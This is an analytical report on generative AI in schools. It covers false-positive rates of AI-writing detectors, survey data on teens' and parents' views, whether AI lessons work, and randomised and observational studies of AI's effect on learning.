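Of the 98 flagged essays, 18 are the students' own work, so nearly one flag in five is wrong. A teacher who has read that the detector is wrong "only 2 percent of the time" may feel 98 percent sure about each flag, but the 2 percent is the share of all honest essays that get flagged.

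The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common cheating is and how often the detector flags human-written work. If AI had written 20 of the 1,000 essays, the detector would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag about 20 others, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. If AI had written 100 and the detector wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the human-written essays, about one flag in twenty would be wrong.

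Small error rates also add up over many essays. If a teacher checks 20 essays by an honest student and each has a 0.5 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, the student has about a 10 percent chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.995²⁰). At 2 percent per essay, the chance is about 33 percent. These calculations assume that the checks are independent. But a student's style carries over between essays, so the errors would fall more heavily on fewer students. Even so, a survey that asks whether students have ever been wrongly flagged can produce a figure of 10 percent even if no detector is very inaccurate.

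An unbiased detector can still produce a racial gap if teachers check some students' work more often than others'. If they check every essay by one group and one in three by another, the first group will get about three times as many wrong flags. Madden and colleagues mention no racial difference in the share of teens whose work a teacher had put through a detector, though they report one by age. But they asked only whether this had ever happened, so the answers would not show a difference in how often teachers checked.

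### Before accusing a student

The Center for Democracy & Technology found that 43 percent of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used an AI detector in the 2024–25 school year, according to The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* (2026). But two-thirds of teachers told the center that their school had given them no guidance on what to do when they suspect a student of using AI, K-12 Dive reported.

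A teacher with doubts about an essay should establish the following before making an accusation:

1. What the assignment allowed, and whether the student knew. This includes grammar checkers and anything another teacher had recommended.
2. Why this essay stood out. If the reason is that the writing seems too good for this student, the teacher should ask whether the same paragraph from a classmate would have raised any doubt.
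3. What the detector's result is worth. The teacher needs the product's name, its error rate on writing by students of this age, if anyone has measured it, and the exact verdict. When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts from GPTZero as AI, wrong flags on essays rose about tenfold.
4. How the student wrote it. Notes, drafts and the document's version history can show an essay growing over several evenings. Their absence proves little, since some students write in one sitting or on paper.
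5. Whether the essay resembles the student's other work, especially writing done in class. This supplies what Garland points out a detector lacks.
6. What the student says. An open request such as "tell me how you got to this argument" leaves room for an innocent answer, and the student should hear the evidence before anyone decides on a penalty.

None of these is decisive alone, because a student can study an AI-written essay well enough to explain it, and a nervous student may explain her own essay badly. If the evidence is still mixed, the teacher can ask for a short supervised piece on the same subject, or leave the grade alone and set the next assignment differently. Fortune describes teachers who now ask students to show their process or add a spoken part to written work, which gives the teachers better evidence before they suspect anyone.

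Talking to the student can be enough to resolve a suspicion of AI use. *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (Gaines, 2025) describes a student named Ostovitz in Prince George's County, Maryland, whose teacher suspected AI use after using a detector. One of the people Gaines interviewed said the teacher dropped the suspicion after a meeting. The district said that the teacher had used the software independently and that its training advises staff not to rely on such tools.

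Schools could also record each flag, along with the evidence, the outcome and the student's race. Over a few years, a large district would have enough cases to see whether teachers flag Black students' work more often and whether those flags are more often wrong. The district would also need to record which essays teachers checked and cleared, because a list of accusations would leave out students who were suspected but never accused.

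## Judging opinions about learning and the effect of class lessons

In spring 2024, teens were more hopeful than parents about generative AI's effect on learning. Forty-four percent of teens expected it to have a positive effect on their learning in school, and 25 percent expected a negative effect. Among parents, 26 percent expected a positive effect on their child's learning in school, 31 percent expected a negative effect, and 8 percent expected no effect. The remaining third or so had no firm view.

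Part of the 18-point gap between teens and parents may come from the wording. Madden and colleagues explain in a footnote that the teens' question also covered schoolwork done at home, while the parents' question mentioned only "learning in school". Both groups were also making predictions, and the survey has no grades or test scores to check them against.

Parents were more pessimistic about particular skills. Fifty-six percent thought their child's use of AI would mostly harm critical thinking, and the figures were 51 percent for writing, 47 percent for generating new ideas and 43 percent for research. Research was also the skill that the largest share of parents (36 percent) thought AI would improve.

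At least 25 percent of parents expected harm to critical thinking without expecting a negative effect on learning (56 − 31). A parent could reasonably think, for instance, that a chatbot teaches facts well but discourages reasoning. The skills question, as printed, also offers only "improve", "harm" and "not change", which may have pushed undecided parents to pick one.

### Differences by race and parents' education

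| Parents' expectation | White teens' parents | Latino teens' parents | Black teens' parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on learning in school | 21% | 29% | 37% |
| Negative effect on learning in school | 34% | 30% | 23% |
| Mostly harm to critical thinking | 61% | 57% | 35% |
| Mostly improvement in critical thinking | 12% | 20% | 24% |
| Mostly harm to writing | 57% | 51% | 28% |
| Mostly improvement in writing | 13% | 21% | 29% |

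The parents of White and Black teens differed by 26 points on whether AI harms critical thinking. The margin of error for that gap is about 9 points, so chance can't explain it. Teens differed in the same direction: 55 percent of Black teens, 50 percent of Latino teens and 38 percent of White teens expected AI to help their learning in school.

Madden and colleagues describe Black teens' parents as more optimistic, but they are optimistic only by comparison. More of these parents expected AI to harm critical thinking than to improve it, and they were evenly split on writing. The report suggests that Black teens worry less about AI "perhaps" because their teachers use it more in class. That could hardly explain their parents' views, since 76 percent of those parents had heard nothing from the school about AI.

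Parents with a college degree were more likely than other parents to expect generative AI to have a positive effect on learning (32 percent against 20), but also more likely to expect it to harm critical thinking (67 against 52), writing (61 against 47) and research skills (51 against 40). Since 32 and 67 add up to 99, it is possible that no college-educated parent expected both a positive effect on learning and harm to critical thinking.

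A simpler explanation is that parents with degrees more often had an opinion. About 26 percent of them gave no firm answer on learning, compared with about 41 percent of other parents. The report concludes that better-educated families are generally "more negative" about AI's effect on education, but this omits that they were also more hopeful about learning.

Forty-two percent of parents weren't sure how AI in schools would affect inequality in education, 27 percent expected little effect, 16 percent thought it would increase inequality and 14 percent thought it would reduce it. Parents with degrees were more likely than others to expect an increase (22 percent vs. 12 percent), and parents of Black teens were more likely than parents of White teens to expect a decrease (22 percent vs. 13 percent).

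### What teens who had lessons said

The main recommendation in *The Dawn of the AI Era* is that adults should talk with young people about AI. The report supports this recommendation by comparing the 37 percent of teens who had had a class discussion or lesson about generative AI with the 53 percent who had not.

| Answer | Had a lesson | Had no lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Had checked AI's output against other sources (users for schoolwork only) | 55% | 43% |
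| Expected a positive effect on their learning at school | 56% | 37% |
| Agreed that AI could help students brainstorm | 84% | 65% |
| Agreed that AI could be used to cheat | 87% | 73% |
| Agreed that students might share personal information with AI | 76% | 62% |
| Disagreed that AI could give students inaccurate content | 17% | 10% |
| Disagreed that AI might be used to create bullying content | 18% | 13% |

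Madden and colleagues conclude that teens who had lessons hold more "nuanced" views, but these teens may simply be more likely to have an opinion. Among all teens, 66 percent agreed that AI could give inaccurate content and between 10 and 17 percent disagreed, so about a fifth did neither. A lesson might move some of these teens to agree and others to disagree. Comparing the share who agreed among teens with and without lessons would show whether this happened, but the report doesn't give those figures.

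Still, the result on inaccuracy is awkward for the recommendation, because a lesson on AI ought to teach the danger of wrong answers. The 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it may be small but is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In its accompanying article for parents, Common Sense Media nevertheless wrote that more communication helps young people recognise AI's "potential to provide inaccurate information". It added that communication makes them more aware of bias, but the report doesn't list bias among the items on which the two groups differed.

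The 12-point gap in checking sources is also uncertain. If about 200 of the 452 teens who used AI for schoolwork had had a lesson and about 200 had not, the margin of error on the gap is between 11 and 12 points, so the true gap could be close to zero or above 20 points.

### Why the comparison doesn't show that lessons work

Madden and colleagues write in their conclusion that talking about AI in schools "makes a difference in how they think about the technology", but on the next page they say the report "does not aim to establish causality". Only the second statement fits the data.

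Teens with and without lessons probably differed before any lesson. Age is one likely difference, and older teens were 20 points more likely to check sources. Suppose 80 percent of the teens with lessons were 15 or older, compared with 60 percent of those without. Age alone would then produce 4 points of the 12-point gap (0.20 × 20). Parents' AI use could add more, since teens whose parent had used AI also checked more often.

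Interest could work in the same way. A student who chooses a computer science course is likely to hear about AI there and to already know that chatbots make mistakes. Interested students may also remember a ten-minute discussion that their classmates have forgotten. And a teacher may hold a lesson because the class already uses AI a lot.

The figures on checking cover only teens who used AI for schoolwork. If lessons encouraged some careful students to start using it, the share of users who check would rise even if nobody had become more careful.

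The report's comparison of teens who have and haven't used AI has the same problem. Sixty-two percent of teens who had used it for schoolwork expected it to help their learning, compared with 32 percent of those who hadn't. The report says that hands-on experience "makes a difference", but teens who expect a tool to help are also more likely to try it, which could explain some of the gap.

A randomised trial could measure the effect of the lessons. Researchers would recruit many classes and draw lots to decide which have the lessons this term and which next term, so the two groups would differ in age, interest and family background only by chance. Some months later, every student would research a topic with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. Counting how many students caught the errors would give better evidence than asking them whether they ever check a chatbot's answers.

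Such a trial would need about 270 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 43 to 55 percent, if each student were assigned separately. Assigning whole classes would require more students, because those in one class share a teacher and tend to behave alike, so each adds less information. If classes had 25 students and differences between classes accounted for a tenth of the variation in checking, the required number would be 3.4 times as large (1 + 24 × 0.1), or about 37 classes in each group.

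### Studies of AI lessons

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop covered how chatbots produce text and why they make mistakes, and students practised judging answers and improving their requests. Two days later, 76 students who had attended and 40 who had not each solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. For each problem, the researchers suggested a request to type in. Half of these requests left out information the chatbot needed, and the researchers didn't tell students which.

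Students from the workshop accepted 52 percent of the faulty requests, compared with 67 percent in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, while the other group did so 28 percent of the time. Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 versus 10.3.

These results favour lessons, but the school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random. The researchers then analysed the students as if each had been assigned individually, which makes the results look more precise than they are. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less keen than the rest, their absence made the workshop group look better than it was. The students also had a chatbot throughout the test, so the study measured how well they used AI and not what they learned. It didn't measure whether they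 checked facts in other sources, which the 2024 survey asked about.

Before the test, students answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI, including how much they trusted it and whether they knew its limits. Their answers had almost no relation to their scores on the science problems, so survey opinions like those in the 2024 comparison may be weak evidence of how well a teen uses a chatbot.

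Other evidence on short lessons is limited or less encouraging. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, which found that a brief lesson did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) compares what students at three schools said about their knowledge and confidence before a workshop (205 students) and after it (163). Students often say they know more just after a workshop, regardless of how much they learned.

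### Experiments with AI help

The survey also couldn't measure whether AI helps or harms learning. To find out, researchers have to give AI to some students and not to others, then test everyone without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) collects 14 randomised studies of this kind, five of them with school-age learners.

The results below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.26 would raise a student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 40th from the top, and a loss of 0.19 would lower the same student to about 58th.

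| Learners | Number | AI help | Result without AI, compared with students who had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school maths, Turkey | 839 in all groups | GPT-4, free to give answers | −0.19 |
| The same trial | | GPT-4 instructed to withhold direct answers | −0.01 |
| Grade 10 physics, China | 349 in two experiments | AI feedback and hints during study | +0.03 to +0.21, none clearly different from zero |
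| Secondary school English, Nigeria | 759 | Practice with a chatbot, guided by a teacher | +0.24 |
| Maths in grades 7 and 8, Sierra Leone | 1,423 | Gemini's Guided Learning in half of weekly lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Beginners in programming, aged 10 to 17 | 69 | A tool that writes code | −0.05 at once, +0.41 a week later (uncertain) |

The Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues is the most often quoted. Students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48 percent better than the others while practising but 17 percent worse on the exam, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). Students given a version that withheld answers avoided the loss.

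However, students with the tutoring version did no better on the exam than students who had no AI. Common Sense Media's August 2026 report on schoolwork cites the Turkish trial as showing that AI designed to tutor "led to both higher grades and more retention", which is right if the comparison is with plain GPT-4.

The two clearest gains came from programmes in which adults decided how students would use AI. In Nigeria, the sessions took place after school with a teacher present, so the teaching may explain some of the gain. In Sierra Leone, Google's LearnLM team was testing a Google product. The same team and the learning platform Eedi ran a smaller British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), with 165 students in five secondary schools. Students tutored with Google's model solved 66 percent of problems on the next topic, compared with 61 percent for those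 tutored only by people. Human tutoring is a demanding comparison, but the trial doesn't show how either group would have done without a tutor.

Requiring some work from the student also seems to help. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards using the same AI tool to learn rather than to get answers. Later test scores rose in four of them. In one, secondary school students who had to take notes while using AI scored 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations higher on later tests than those who used it without notes.

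In one experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 7 percentage points higher than the others on a test straight afterwards and 4 points higher a week later, though the second result is less certain. Nobody could use AI during the tests. Study time was fixed, so the students couldn't use AI to finish early, as a teenager can with homework.

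Contractor and Reyes also report that the gains faded for students who had AI do the writing for them. This fits the Turkish result, but only seven students were in that group.

### Homework and exams over two years

Most of these trials lasted from under an hour to a few weeks, and researchers usually chose the tool. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied students who chose for themselves. They combined the school records of 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county with a survey asking when each had started using AI.

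Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher and they finished each assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64. But their scores on monthly exams, taken without AI, were 20 percent lower. Scores on high school and college entrance exams fell by about as much over roughly two years.

The losses were concentrated among the 81 percent of users who finished homework faster than the quickest non-users and still got high marks, which suggests that AI was doing the work. Exam results were similar for non-users and for users who spent as long on homework as they did.

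In this observational study, Strömberg and colleagues compared changes in each user's scores with changes over the same months among students who never used AI. The method assumes that, without AI, both groups' scores would have changed in the same way. But a student who was losing interest in school might start copying answers from a chatbot and also do worse in exams, and the lower scores would then be wrongly attributed to AI. Students reported when they had started using AI, although teachers had told them to look up when they registered for the tools.

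The size of the loss, 1.4 standard deviations, is another reason for caution. It is about seven times the loss in the Turkish trial. The researchers point out that averaging each student's marks over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of scores and so inflates this figure. Measured within single subjects, the loss is about half as large but still more than three times the Turkish one. Years of copied homework could plausibly do more damage than one practice session. But about 80 percent of the students used AI by June 2025, and if each of them eventually lost 20 percent, the county's average would fall by about 16 percent. A good test of the finding would be to compare the county's entrance exam results with those of places where fewer students used AI.

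### What teens said in spring 2026

Teens' own reports are as mixed as the experiments. In interviews between 30 April and 14 May 2026 for the August 2026 schoolwork survey, NORC asked the 665 users of AI for schoolwork how far they agreed with four statements:

- 66 percent agreed that AI helps them understand their schoolwork, "not just finish it faster".
- 51 percent agreed that it makes them a more successful student.
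- 39 percent felt they were missing out on learning when they used AI to complete assignments.
- 38 percent agreed that they come up with fewer of their own ideas because AI is available.

The shares of users who agreed with the first and third statements add up to 105 percent, so at least 5 percent agreed with both. The two answers are consistent if these users use AI differently from day to day.

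Common Sense Media later describes the 38 percent as teens who find it "harder" to generate ideas. But the statement was about having fewer ideas, which could also mean that they try less often. That would be less worrying than losing the ability.

Students sometimes misjudge what AI does for them. In the undergraduate experiment, those who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 26 points, while those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3. The real effect was about 4. The second group's accuracy is some reason to take the 66 percent figure seriously, since all of those teens had used AI for schoolwork. But the undergraduates had just taken a test without AI, and many of the teens may not have.

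Teens were also asked to pick the top three skills for their future from a list of seven. Working well with others was chosen by 55 percent, fact checking and critical thinking by 50 percent, and using AI tools effectively by 21 percent. In 2024, 56 percent had said students needed to learn AI skills for their careers. Teens haven't necessarily changed their minds, because they could consider a skill necessary without putting it in their top three.

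Common Sense Media says that teens who use AI for schoolwork chose fact checking and critical thinking more often than those who don't (31 percent against 19). These can't be the percentages within each group if 50 percent of all teens chose it, because the overall percentage would have to fall between them. The two figures add up to 50, so they are probably shares of all teens. If so, dividing by the size of each group (70 and 30 percent of teens) shows that about 44 percent of users chose it, compared with about 63 percent of non-users, which is the reverse of the published claim.

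### The Brookings judgment

In January 2026, the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh its benefits. It based this conclusion on interviews and existing studies rather than a new experiment, and it considered children's social and emotional development as well as their learning.

The 14 randomised studies are partial evidence against Brookings's verdict. They found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a range of 0.08 to 0.29, but nine of them tested university or medical students, and the average covers only test scores. A single verdict also covers very different uses. The Turkish trial, for example, found a loss with one version of GPT-4 and none with another. Brookings's view is better supported for teenagers who choose their own tools and use them unsupervised. The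 Chinese records come closest to that situation, and most users in them seem to have had AI do their homework.
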